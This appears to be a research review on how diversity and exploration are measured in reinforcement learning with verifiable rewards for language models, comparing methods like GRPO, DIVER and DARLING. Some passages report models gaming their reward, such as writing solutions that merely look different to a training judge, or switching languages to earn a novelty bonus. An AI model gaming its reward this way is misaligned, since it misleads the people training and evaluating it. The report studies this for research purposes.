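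In the next table, pass@32 is the percentage of OlympiadBench problems solved, and coverage is the average over 150 MATH problems.

| Model | 3B: pass@32 | 3B: coverage over 16 | 7B: pass@32 | 7B: coverage over 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 60.3 | 2.30 | 66.5 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 64.4 | 1.79 | 71.7 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 63.9 | 1.85 | 66.2 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, textual | 65.9 | 1.52 | 72.2 | 1.52 |
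| DIVER, equations | 66.7 | 1.88 | 71.1 | 1.57 |

GRPO raised the 3B model's pass@32 by about four points, but the model's approach coverage fell by 22 percent. A paper that measured exploration by pass@32 would report an improvement, even though the model used fewer approaches on the problems where Lee and colleagues could count them.

DQO and the equation version of DIVER had slightly higher coverage than GRPO at 3B, but not at 7B. Every trained model had lower coverage than its starting checkpoint. The small advantage at 3B is probably noise, since coverage over three training runs averaged 1.71 for GRPO, 1.69 for DQO and 1.75 for the equation version of DIVER, with standard deviations of about 0.1. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged the original 3B models, all three diversity methods scored slightly below GRPO.

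The evidence for a fall from the starting checkpoint is much stronger at 3B. The fall was at least four standard deviations for every method and appeared under both judges. The 7B figures come from single runs, and GRPO's fall of 0.20 there is only about twice the variation between runs at 3B, so that result is tentative. The claim that DIVER and DQO narrow a 7B model more than GRPO does is also tentative.

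Longer training did not help. After 200 steps, the 3B model's coverage was 1.45 with GRPO and 1.59 with DQO. But DQO's single-attempt accuracy was 25.9 percent, compared with 31.4 percent for GRPO, and had not improved since step 100. DQO may have kept more approaches partly because the model learned less.

The choice of problems limits what we can conclude about exploration from these results. A problem qualified only if every 3B checkpoint, including the untrained one, solved it at least 16 times in 64 attempts. The models could already solve these problems fairly often, and a model that loses approaches on them could still find new ones on problems it rarely solves. The problems also come from the MATH training set, which was used for reinforcement learning. Unless the researchers held them out, the models may have lost more approaches on these problems than they would on new ones. The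 experiments cover only small models and mathematics, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that other fields may need a different definition of approach.

### More ways to write the same solution

The textual version of DIVER did increase the diversity it rewarded. Between steps 25 and 100, rollouts became less alike in their wording, even though coverage was lower at the end of training than at the start. To find out where the gain came from, Lee and colleagues separated pairs of solutions by whether they shared an approach:

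textual diversity = a × D_same + (1 − a) × D_different,

where a is the share of pairs with the same approach, and D_same and D_different are the average textual distances for the two kinds of pair. A change in textual diversity can come from either distance or from a change in a. They found that 80.6 percent of the gain came from greater distances between solutions with the same approach.

That percentage depends on how many pairs share an approach to begin with. If 80 percent do, and all distances rise equally, 80 percent of the gain will come from same-approach pairs even though training did not favour them. The result still shows that DIVER's higher score came mainly from more varied versions of the same approaches, not from a wider mix of approaches.

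The test of DIVER's equation version avoids this problem by holding the mix of approaches in each set fixed. Lee and colleagues compared sets of four solutions that all used one approach with sets that had two solutions from each of two approaches. The share of distinct equations rose sharply in the single-approach sets and stayed fairly steady in the mixed sets. The model had learned to write different equations while solving the problem in the same way.

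### Rewarding the judge's verdict

If measures of text reward the wrong thing, training could instead reward the number of approaches the judge counts. Lee and colleagues tried this on the 3B model with a cheaper judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which grouped the correct rollouts for each problem by approach during training. In the main version, each correct rollout earned a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of rollouts in its group. Eight correct rollouts with one approach earn a total bonus of 2.83, a split of seven and one earns 3.65, and an even split between two approaches earns 4. The bonus therefore favours both more approaches and a better balance between them.

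Afterwards, they measured coverage twice, with the judge that had supplied the reward and with GPT-5.2, which had played no part in training.

| Model | Coverage over 16, training judge | Coverage over 16, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| GRPO | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Smoothed 1/√n | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Bonus of 1/n | 1.71 | 1.49 |

With the main version, coverage fell by 18 percent according to the training judge and by 38 percent according to GPT-5.2. Before training, GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than the training judge did, but within the first few steps it was counting fewer. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that looked different to one judge without using more approaches.

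All three versions gave the same result, so an unlucky run probably doesn't explain it, but the experiment covers only one model size and one training judge. Human labels for the final solutions would test the conclusion more directly than a second model can. Still, the choice of judge would have changed the published result, because by the training judge's count the smoothed bonus preserved more approaches than GRPO. Pass@32 would also have appeared to favour the bonus, at 65.0 percent for the main version and 66.2 for the bonus of 1/n, compared with 64.4 for GRPO.

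### What other reported successes rest on

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train models with DARLING, which multiplies each response's quality reward by the share of other responses that differ from it in meaning. They use a classifier to determine whether two responses mean the same thing. For mathematics, they trained it on verdicts from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Compared with GRPO, DARLING raised average pass@128 on four competition benchmarks by 7.6 points for a 4B model and 10.2 points for a 14B model, with smaller gains on single attempts.

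These are substantial gains in problem coverage, but Li and colleagues measure diversity in mathematics by pass@k and do not count approaches. The reward could raise pass@128 without adding new approaches. Suppose all correct rollouts share one approach and the classifier treats wrong rollouts as different from them. On a hard problem where two of eight rollouts are correct, each correct rollout differs from six of the other seven and receives a reward of 0.86. On an easier problem where six are correct, each correct rollout receives only 0.29. After subtracting the group average, a correct rollout counts nine times as much on the harder problem as on the easier one, compared with three times under a plain right-or-wrong reward. DARLING would then resemble training on pass@N, which also shifts weight towards problems the model seldom solves.

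For open-ended prompts, Li and colleagues count distinct responses on NoveltyBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave 5.28 distinct responses before training, 2.08 after GRPO and 5.49 after DARLING. These counts are direct evidence of variety, but they are not fully independent of the training reward, because the benchmark's classifier and the reward classifier were trained on the same human-labelled data. A model that learned to exploit the reward classifier might also exploit the benchmark's.

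They also tried replacing the classifier with a reward for four-word sequences that no other response contained. In mathematics, the model often earned this reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. The model trained with this reward had an average pass@128 of 54.5 percent, compared with 53.4 for GRPO and 61.0 for DARLING. The classifier was clearly the better reward, but the comparison does not show that it increased the number of approaches the model used.

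In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu and colleagues come closer to rewarding strategies directly. They use a larger model from the same family to group rollouts by strategy, then divide each rollout's advantage by n^α, where n is the size of its group and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 1, a correct rollout that shares its strategy with three others gets a quarter of the weight it would get alone. The same division applies to wrong rollouts, so a common mistake receives a smaller penalty per rollout than an unusual one.

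Their main measure of success is pass@k, which they also summarise by the average height of its curve. For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME, over budgets of up to 64 attempts, this average was 0.160 with their method, 0.116 with GRPO and 0.131 for the starting checkpoint. On the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, their model and the starting checkpoint tied at 0.291 over budgets of up to 256. Their method also kept token entropy higher than GRPO did. Neither pass@k nor token entropy counts strategies. Their hand-checked comparison with human methods used the starting checkpoint, not a GRPO model.

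This weighting is similar to the 1/n bonus that failed in Lee and colleagues' experiment. However, Lee and colleagues added the bonus to the reward, while the weighting scales the whole advantage, and Hu and colleagues used larger models for both training and judging. The failure therefore doesn't show that Hu and colleagues' method fails too, but it makes a count by an independent judge necessary.

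Fu and colleagues come closest to such a count. Their effective-entropy bonus led to more strategy groups among eight correct solutions than GRPO did, and the reward did not use the method that counted the groups. This may be an exception to the pattern Lee and colleagues found. But the groups are based on embeddings, and an entropy bonus can encourage paraphrase, one of the changes that make embedding distances misleading. Having people or a separate judge sort the same solutions would show whether the extra groups are new strategies or new wording.

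## Why the measures rank the same models differently

Lee and colleagues found that pass@32 could rise while approach coverage fell, and on the Countdown puzzle a model became more accurate while finding fewer solutions. Measures can disagree like this even when each is exact. Three invented models show how the same outputs can lead to different rankings.

### Three models and one problem

The problem has one right answer, which a model can reach by approach A, B or C.

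| Model | Right answers | Approaches behind them | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% of attempts | always A | always the same one |
| Q | 50% | A and B, 25% each | always the same one |
| R | 30% | A, B and C, 10% each | seven, 10% each |

The next table scores the models on six measures. The last three rows use the exact probabilities, as if from a very large sample. For the Vendi scores, two outputs have similarity 1 if they share both an approach and a final answer, and 0 otherwise. Each wrong answer counts as one kind of output.

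| Measure | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@8 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.942 |
| Expected approaches in 8 attempts | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.71 |
| Expected approaches in 8 correct solutions | 1.00 | 1.99 | 2.88 |
| Effective number of final answers | 2 | 2 | 7.2 |
| Vendi score, all outputs | 2 | 2.83 | 10 |
| Vendi score, correct-only | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Q does at least as well as P on every row, but Q ranks above R on some rows and below it on others. Four things explain the differences: whether the measure counts errors, how a model divides its successes among approaches, how many outputs the measure uses, and what makes two outputs different.

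### Whether errors count

R comes last on pass@8 because it fails more often. The chance that all eight attempts fail is 0.5^8 for P and Q and 0.7^8 for R, which gives pass@8 scores of 0.996 and 0.942.

The same errors put R first on the effective number of final answers, which is the exponential of answer entropy. R's answer entropy is −0.3 log 0.3 − 7 × 0.1 log 0.1 = 1.97, and its exponential is 7.2. P and Q each divide their attempts evenly between two answers, so each scores 2. R's errors also raise its Vendi score on all outputs, because they make up seven of its ten equally common kinds of output.

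R still leads on the correct-only Vendi score because it uses the most approaches. If R always used approach A when it was right, its score on all outputs would be 7.2, above Q's 2.83, but its correct-only score would be 1, below Q's 2. Leaving out the errors would then reverse the ranking.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a training method that spreads learning more evenly over correct solutions, and compares it with methods that encourage entropy. The entropy methods did not reliably increase the share of distinct equations among correct solutions, and sometimes reduced it. The proposed method raised that share above GRPO's by 45 percent on AIME and 13 percent on MATH. These results support the claim that entropy over all outputs is a poor guide to variety among correct ones. The higher share is weaker evidence of new approaches, because a model can write different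 equations while following the same plan.

### How a model divides its successes

P and Q differ only in how they divide their correct solutions among approaches. They have the same accuracy and the same final answers, so pass@8 and the effective number of final answers are the same for both.

Eight correct solutions from P always use one approach. Eight from Q omit a given approach with probability 0.5^8, so they use 2 × (1 − 0.5^8) = 1.99 distinct approaches on average. Eight from R omit any given one of its three approaches with probability (2/3)^8, so they use 3 × (1 − (2/3)^8) = 2.88 on average.

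Two models that use the same approaches can still score differently on some measures if one uses them less evenly. Suppose Q used approach A in 49 percent of its attempts and B in 1 percent, instead of splitting them evenly. Its pass@8 would still be 0.996, but its correct-only Vendi score would fall from 2 to 1.10. The expected number of distinct approaches among eight correct solutions would also fall, from 1.99 to 1.15. Among 256 correct solutions, it would be 1.99, almost the same as for an even split, because a sample that large would nearly always include the rare approach.

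Fu and colleagues report a case in which the division of correct solutions among strategies changed but pass@N barely did. On MATH500, their bonus for effective entropy raised the 7B model's pass@32 from 92.4 to 92.6 percent. On the 441 problems they used to compare strategies, the average number of strategy groups in eight correct solutions rose by 0.37 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.50). The largest group's share fell from 68 to 61 percent, and the effective number of groups rose from 1.97 to 2.24. Both variety and balance increased, at least as measured by their embedding-based grouping.

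### How many outputs the measure uses

Q finds more approaches than R in eight attempts because it produces more correct solutions, four on average compared with R's 2.4. When the models are compared on eight correct solutions each, Q finds fewer approaches than R.

For eight attempts, the formula gives 2 × (1 − 0.75^8) = 1.80 for Q and 3 × (1 − 0.9^8) = 1.71 for R. The gap closes as the number of attempts increases.

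| Attempts | Approaches found by Q | Approaches found by R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 1.71 |
| 9 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| 10 | 1.89 | 1.95 |
| 32 | 2.00 | 2.90 |

Q ranks above R with nine or fewer attempts and below it with ten or more. The same two models would therefore rank differently in different papers, with Q first in one that reports only eight attempts and R first in one that reports 32.

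Models can reasonably be compared at equal attempts, which shows what someone with a fixed sampling budget can expect to get, or at equal numbers of correct solutions, which shows how varied a model's correct solutions are regardless of how often it is correct. Someone limited to eight attempts should prefer Q, even though R's correct solutions are more varied.

### What makes two outputs different

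P and Q tie on final answers, and Q has more diverse approaches, but measuring a finer unit, such as wording, can put P ahead. Suppose P writes approach A in five equally common wordings, while Q has one wording for each of its two approaches. Among correct solutions, the effective number of wordings is then five for P and two for Q, although P uses only one approach. Lee and colleagues found this problem in real solutions, where common measures sometimes gave two versions of one approach a higher diversity score than two different approaches.

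Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, found that measures of wording and meaning moved in opposite directions during training. Their method trains one model, the explorer, with a bonus for correct solutions unfamiliar to a small prediction network. It then selects the shortest usable correct solution to each problem and trains a second model, the student, on those solutions. The student then gets ordinary reinforcement learning without the bonus. In the longer version, each student starts another round.

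Over successive rounds, the student's accuracy and semantic diversity generally rose while its lexical diversity fell. Measuring only wording would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from measuring meaning about whether the student was narrowing. Selecting the shortest solutions may have made the wording more uniform, which would explain part of the difference. The trends are averages over three models, so they may not hold equally for each.

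When Punjwani and Goldblum instead added the novelty bonus directly to DAPO, lexical diversity, answer diversity and token entropy all increased, but mathematical accuracy fell slightly. They conclude that lexical diversity is a poor target for exploration. They also treat their own method's higher pass@k as a sign that its correct solutions are more diverse. The measure of semantic diversity is better evidence for that claim, because pass@k can rise even when the model finds no new solutions to problems it already solves.

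Diversity can also be measured over units smaller than a whole solution. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) compares rules for choosing where to split a rollout into several continuations. It measures diversity by the embedding distance between the blocks of text that follow the same split. Splitting at the most uncertain tokens produced the greatest distance, but a lower pass rate than rules that ignored uncertainty. Splitting according to the uncertainty of whole sentences produced the highest pass rate with little loss of distance. Continuations that differ greatly just after a split may differ only in phrasing, and can still contain the same mistake later.

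### Opposite diversity trends with similar pass@32

Rath and colleagues tested whether pass@N reflects changes in diversity. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, each of which the starting checkpoint had solved in one to seven of eight attempts.

They compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which draws eight rollouts per problem and trains the model to reproduce the shortest correct one. A second version of RFT added a penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint. Each method ran for 187 steps with three random seeds. They then tested the models on 100 new GSM8K problems, with 32 rollouts per problem.

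The diversity columns show the change between the first and last evaluations during training. The pass@N columns show the final scores.

| Method | Token entropy | Unique answers | Answer entropy | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | +0.028 | +0.56 | +0.091 | 0.571 | 0.910 | 0.972 |
| RFT with penalty | +0.032 | +0.52 | +0.082 | 0.574 | 0.908 | 0.967 |
| GRPO | −0.055 | −1.30 | −0.164 | 0.634 | 0.914 | 0.969 |

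All three diversity measures rose in every RFT run and fell in every GRPO run, but pass@32 differed by at most 0.005 between methods. Someone who used pass@32 to measure diversity would see almost no difference between the methods, even though they had opposite effects on entropy.

Part of the difference in diversity between GRPO and RFT comes from accuracy. GRPO raised pass@1 by about five points over the starting checkpoint, while RFT lowered it by one to two points. This difference in accuracy accounts for most of the gap in unique answers.

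The check on correct solutions alone is better evidence. The share of distinct three-word sequences in those solutions was 0.436 after GRPO, and 0.512 and 0.509 after the two versions of RFT. Because the check compares only trained models, it doesn't show whether GRPO reduced the variety of wording or RFT increased it.

Solution length is unlikely to explain the overall pattern of differences between methods, although RFT trains on short solutions. Rath and colleagues added two different length penalties to GRPO, with one run each, and both runs still reduced token entropy, unique answers and answer entropy by almost as much as ordinary GRPO. The earlier check on solutions cut to the same maximum length is also evidence against this explanation.

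Pass@32 also had little room to show a difference, because a score of 0.97 left only about three of the 100 problems unsolved. Rath and colleagues therefore tested the models on 100 problems from the two hardest levels of MATH-500, with 16 attempts each. Pass@16 stayed below 0.67, which left plenty of room for improvement. GRPO led both versions of RFT at N = 1 and N = 2, but the researchers could not detect a difference from N = 4 onward.

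That result does not show that the methods were equal. In a simulation of the GSM8K comparison, the true gap at pass@8 or pass@32 had to be 2 to 3 points for the test to detect it 80 percent of the time. The observed gaps were between 0.5 and 2 points, so the test could easily have missed real differences of that size.

The experiment therefore can't prove on its own that pass@N misses diversity, but the formula for pass@N proves it. The experiment adds a practical case in which correct solutions differed in wording and pass@32 did not clearly reflect this difference.

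On the hard problems, the starting checkpoint had the highest average score at every N. RFT was 3 to 3.5 points below it at N = 1, 2 and 4, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. GRPO was 0.7 points below it at N = 1 and 3.7 points below at N = 16, but neither difference was statistically significant. GRPO's early lead over RFT therefore came from a smaller drop below the checkpoint. On the easiest two levels of MATH-500, GRPO raised pass@1 by 2.6 to 3.3 points, so the lack of improvement was specific to the harder problems.

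These results come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each method had three seeds, but a logging fault erased the GSM8K rollouts for one of them, so the correct-only check uses two. GRPO and RFT also differ in several ways, including whether they learn from wrong rollouts, so the experiment can't isolate the cause of the gap in diversity.

### When only good outputs count

Errors also affect the ranking on open-ended tasks, where no single answer is right. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models, models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and models trained further towards responses that people or a reward model prefer. This further training, called preference tuning, used either reinforcement learning or direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

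For programming, they wrote 108 prompts that describe an input and ask for any function that processes it. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a value on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they returned identical outputs on all the tests, even if their code differed. The main score, effective semantic diversity, is the number of different valid programs divided by 32.

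The next table compares models trained with reinforcement learning with their SFT counterparts. Differences are in standard deviations, and positive values mean the reinforcement-learning models scored higher.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Share of valid programs | +3.19 |
| Different valid programs per 32 outputs | +2.49 |
| Diversity of wording | −1.20 |
| Diversity of code structure | −2.43 |
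| Embedding distance | −2.29 |
| Difference in behaviour between valid programs | −3.12 |

The reinforcement-learning models score lower on diversity of wording, structure and embeddings, but they produce more distinct valid programs. The last row shows that their valid programs repeat one another more often. Shypula and colleagues explain that the number of distinct programs rises because the models produce more good outputs, not because those outputs are more varied. Likewise, the more accurate of Q and R finds more approaches in eight attempts but fewer in eight correct solutions.

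The last row needs a different formula because the models produced different numbers of valid outputs. Suppose two models divide their valid outputs evenly among the same four programs, but one produces eight and the other produces 32.

| Measure | 8 valid outputs | 32 valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of different programs | 3.60 | 4.00 |
| Different programs ÷ valid outputs | 0.45 | 0.12 |
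| Chance that two valid outputs differ | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The count favours the model with more valid outputs. Dividing it by the number of outputs gives the ratio, which has the opposite bias. Shypula and colleagues avoid both biases by using the chance that a pair of outputs differs, which is the same calculation as PCMD.

The evidence for programming is consistent, but it comes from few models. The comparison with SFT uses three reinforcement-learning models and three kinds of prompt, giving nine pairs. Models trained with reinforcement learning did not differ detectably in effective diversity from those trained with DPO, so the gain over SFT may come from preference training in general. The threshold for validity is also low, since a program can be valid without doing anything useful.

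For creative writing, Shypula and colleagues used 100 story prompts and asked a language model to judge the stories' quality and similarity. Each pair's score was the product of the two stories' quality scores and 1 minus their similarity. The next table shows their results for the Llama 3.1 8B family, averaged over three kinds of prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Quality | Difference between stories | Quality-weighted diversity |
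|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.9 | 71.7 | 9.3 |
| SFT | 57.2 | 58.6 | 19.4 |
| DPO | 88.4 | 31.6 | 19.2 |
| GRPO | 90.2 | 26.9 | 19.3 |

The GRPO model's stories are much more alike than the base model's, but its quality-weighted diversity is about twice as high. Counting quality also removes the diversity gap between the GRPO and SFT models, but does not reverse it.

Shypula and colleagues report a stronger result for writing, with reinforcement-learning models 2.76 standard deviations above SFT models on the weighted measure. Their raw scores do not support this result. The reinforcement-learning model scored higher in four of the nine matching pairs, and the SFT model scored 0.6 points higher on average. The reversal against SFT is therefore well supported for programming but not for creative writing.

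The result also depends on how much weight the formula gives to quality. Quality enters the formula twice, so an improvement in story quality from 57 to 90 multiplies a model's score by about 2.5, which roughly offsets a fall of more than half in the difference between stories. A formula that gave quality less weight would have favoured SFT.

Dividing a diversity score by model size can change the ranking. Larger models tended to produce more distinct valid programs in 32 attempts. But when Shypula and colleagues divided the score by the number of parameters, smaller models scored higher, often those with around 500 million. The first comparison is useful to someone limited by the number of outputs, and the second to someone limited by computing power.

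### Different questions and real contradictions

Many results that seem to conflict measure different things. In experiments by Orney and colleagues, a model trained with Poly-EPO used more strategies in its correct solutions and had a higher pass@k on test problems. Adding a simpler bonus for rare strategies to GRPO kept the number of strategies on training problems roughly constant during training, but the base model overtook that model on test problems with as few as 32 attempts per problem.

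A student project that applied Poly-EPO to programming problems found a similar separation. The number of strategies among correct programs began to rise after about 200 steps, but pass@N was statistically indistinguishable from GRPO's up to N = 256. The project used less than a tenth as much training as the original work, so it doesn't refute the original result. The similar pass@N also doesn't show that the extra strategies were useless, since P and Q have the same pass@N even though Q can use an approach that P cannot.

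Studies also appear to disagree about which training method reduces diversity most. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that self-distillation matched or exceeded reinforcement learning on average performance but produced less varied outputs. Rath and colleagues found the largest reductions with GRPO, while their single self-distillation run changed token entropy by only −0.003. However, token entropy was also lower after GRPO than after self-distillation on the science questions in Nicolicioiu and colleagues' study. Nicolicioiu and colleagues base their conclusion on other measures, including how many kinds of solution the models used.

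Nicolicioiu and colleagues argue that ideal reinforcement learning preserves the ratios between the probabilities of equally correct rollouts, but in the equation from Sinha and colleagues, it favours whichever correct outcome is already more likely. These claims can both be true if training does not reach the ideal, because the first describes the best possible final model and the second describes the path of the updates.

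Kim and colleagues disagree with Rath and colleagues about whether GRPO raises token entropy. This disagreement is closer to a real contradiction, because both compared each trained model with its own starting checkpoint. Their results rule out the claim that GRPO always lowers token entropy, but both measurements can be right, since the experiments differed in many ways.

Two results directly contradict each other only if they are incompatible and measure the same quantity under the same conditions. Lee and colleagues found such a contradiction when two judges counted approaches in the same trained models, and one found more with the smoothed diversity bonus than with GRPO while the other found fewer. If both judges were meant to apply the same definition, at least one made serious errors. In Shypula and colleagues' paper, the summary of the creative writing results also conflicts with the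 raw results. Rerunning the statistical test on the raw scores could settle that conflict.

Measures can also agree. *Know Thy Reasoner* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with instruction-tuned and RLVR models from three families. Lexical and embedding-based measures both supported the expectation that base models are more diverse than tuned ones. The two groups also responded differently when part of the sampling budget was spent on refining a few attempts. This mostly helped tuned models or left them unchanged, but it left base models near their baseline or made them worse.

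Agreement between measures is the strongest evidence when the measures have different weaknesses. If both include wrong rollouts, for example, a base model's extra mistakes can raise both scores. Comparing equal numbers of correct solutions from each model would test whether the base model also uses more approaches.

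## Measuring exploration while training is under way

A test after training can miss exploration that happened during it. Suppose one method tries four approaches to a problem, finds that one works far more often than the others, and settles on it, while another method uses that approach from the start. The two finished models have the same pass@N, approach coverage and Vendi score, although only the first method searched. Song and colleagues point out that settling on one approach is often the intended result in reinforcement-learning theory, where exploration is meant to find the best way of acting, not to preserve variety.

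A model can also stop producing solutions that it found earlier in training. Zhou and Li sampled 320 attempts per Countdown puzzle from the PPO model at step 50 and again at step 275, and only 31 percent of the different solutions from step 50 reappeared. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* followed problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The model could solve some of them by the second pass through the training data but no longer could by the twentieth, so a test at the end would not show that it had ever solved them.

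Token entropy measured only at the end of training can miss differences that appeared earlier. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B had to continue partial solutions written by a weaker model on about a fifth of its training problems. Its entropy was higher than with ordinary GRPO early in training, but similar by the end.

### What a group of rollouts must contain

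GRPO learns from a group of eight attempts only if at least one succeeds and at least one fails. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)^8 − p^8.

| p | At least one success (pass@8) | All eight correct | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| 0.05 | 33.7% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| 0.50 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.90 | 100.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
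| 0.99 | 100.0% | 92.3% | 7.7% |

With a group size of 8, the chance of a training signal on problems the model rarely solves is almost exactly pass@8. Pass@N on the training problems, with N equal to the group size, therefore measures how often a group contains a success to reinforce.

*Knapsack RL* (2025) sampled rollouts in groups of eight and tracked the share that contributed to the update. That share stayed below 60 percent and fell to about 20 percent by 1,000 iterations. Such a fall could mean that the model has mastered most problems or that it can no longer solve them, so the paper counts all-correct and all-wrong groups separately.

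The same distinction applies to Shen and colleagues' method, which produced more mixed groups than GRPO but a lower average reward. Some of the extra mixed groups may come from problems that the model would otherwise have solved every time but sometimes failed after a misleading start. A fall in the number of all-wrong groups would be better evidence of new successes.

A model may still be able to solve a problem when every attempt in a group fails. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts on 147 of 2,000 competition problems, and that most of these problems gave no signal throughout training. But a model with a success rate of p = 0.02 per attempt on a problem would fail all 64 attempts 27 percent of the time, and some of its groups of eight attempts would still contain a success.

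The model may also keep trying the wrong strategy. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) gave models further attempts at problems where every attempt in the first group had failed. The models solved substantially more of these problems when steered to the best alternative strategy, so repeating one strategy had caused many of the failures. The researchers chose the alternative using evaluation results, which a real training run would not have.

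### How many successful groups a run needs

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested how many successes a model needs before it learns a rare action. They trained small language models from scratch on a text puzzle in which a familiar tool usually removes an obstacle. Sometimes that tool has permanently stopped working, and the player must switch to another. They controlled how often a model would try this switch by changing how often the pretraining games showed it.

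Before reinforcement learning, one study used the base model to calculate the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch tools and win. This number is the sum, over all groups in the planned run, of each group's chance of containing such an attempt. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning to switch was 10% when the expected number was 10, 50% when it was about 35, and 90% when it was 80.

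The number of groups mattered more than the number of attempts. With a total of 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs learned to switch when each group had four attempts, but only one of ten did when each group had 256. A second success in the same group adds little because the first already sets the update's direction. Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from one of ten to all ten, since each repeat gives the model another chance to succeed.

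The calculation counts only successes that use the new action. Most rewards in this puzzle go to the familiar tool, so a model can have high training accuracy while the switch becomes rarer. Likewise, pass@N on ordinary mathematics problems can overstate the signal for a rare approach, because it also counts successes by common ones. The figure of 35 is not a suitable target elsewhere, because it comes from models with at most 85 million parameters and shifted with the learning rate, optimizer and model size.

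### Rescued and lost problems

*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) compares methods by the problems they solve during training. The paper's own method, Perturbed Parameter Policy Optimization (3PO), adds random noise to the model's parameters before generating rollouts, and learns how much to add to each parameter. Unlike a higher temperature, this noise can change which token is most likely.

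The method has three versions, each with 16 rollouts per problem. B3PO generates all 16 with one noisy copy of the model. M3PO uses four copies and scores each copy's four rollouts as a separate group. C3PO also uses four copies but scores all 16 rollouts as one group.

A problem counts as rescued when every GRPO rollout fails but the other method succeeds at least once, and as lost when the reverse happens. During training of Olmo-3-7B on mathematics, M3PO and C3PO rescued more problems than they lost throughout, while B3PO's advantage shrank in the later steps. Three methods that act on token probabilities did not rescue more than they lost. One of these, Polaris, raises the temperature when entropy falls. It lost many more problems than it rescued, and its rollouts often contained no readable answer.

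Venkatkrishna and colleagues object to judging exploration by pass@N after training, because it measures how well the finished model explores, and training often reduces that ability while improving accuracy on a single attempt. They also reject token entropy. Under C3PO, Olmo-3-7B's entropy fell rapidly even though the method kept rescuing problems.

Their objection is sound if the claim is about the search during training. But their own measure is itself a form of pass@N. Problems that both methods solve cancel out, so

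rescued − lost = problems solved by 3PO − problems solved by GRPO.

Dividing the difference between the two counts by the number of problems gives the difference in pass@16 on the training problems. For M3PO it gives the difference in pass@4, because GRPO's groups were cut to four rollouts for that comparison, so M3PO's result is not directly comparable with C3PO's. As in the comparison by Hayes and colleagues, the separate counts also show how many problems each method solved that the other did not.

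A rescue can also come from better learning instead of a wider search. Each method trains its own model, so by the later steps the two models have learned different things, and one that has become better at mathematics will solve problems that the other cannot. C3PO's model became slightly more accurate, averaging 44.0 percent on six benchmarks compared with 43.0 for GRPO's, and a repeat with three random seeds gave an average gain of 0.9 points. Researchers could isolate the effect of the search by sampling the same checkpoint with and without noise. The reported benchmark scores cover only single attempts, so they don't show whether C3PO's search left the finished model able to solve more problems at large N.

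### Searching over a run and varying a batch

Song and colleagues distinguish historical exploration, which means trying many different answers over the whole run, from batch exploration, which means giving different answers in one set of rollouts. A model can do either without the other. Each time it sees a question, it could give eight copies of whichever answer it has tried least, so that it tries many answers over the run but never varies them within a batch. It could also give the same eight different answers every time, in which case each batch is varied but no new answers are tried after the first.

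Historical exploration can be measured by counting the training questions solved so far. When GRPO was compared with the unchanged base model using the same number of rollouts, GRPO solved questions faster at first, but the base model eventually solved more. GRPO fell behind because updates on solved questions also changed its answers to unsolved ones. Unsolved questions give no reward signal, so if the model learned each question separately, it would keep answering them as the base model does and would not fall behind.

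On unsolved questions, GRPO had produced fewer different answers on average than the base model, which supports this explanation. However, each average covers the questions that its own model had not solved, so the two sets of questions differ, and harder questions may lead to more varied mistakes. Comparing only the questions that neither model had solved would remove this problem.

Running totals of solved problems should also be compared with the base model's, because repeated sampling can raise them even if the model does not improve. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which trains without correct answers, followed 3,795 problems that had no success in the first eight rollouts. By the end of training, the model had solved about 65 percent of them at least once. A model that never improved and had a 2 percent chance of success on every rollout would solve about 80 percent within ten groups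 of eight rollouts. The paper also reports that average accuracy on these problems rose to about 49 percent, which repeated sampling alone is unlikely to explain.

Song and colleagues designed a bonus for each kind of exploration. The bonus for historical exploration, called UCB after the "upper confidence bound" methods it adapts, depends on n(a), the number of times the training run has produced answer a to a given question.

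| Method | Bonus for a rollout with answer a | Example |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1/√n(a) | 1 for an answer seen once, 0.1 for one seen 100 times |
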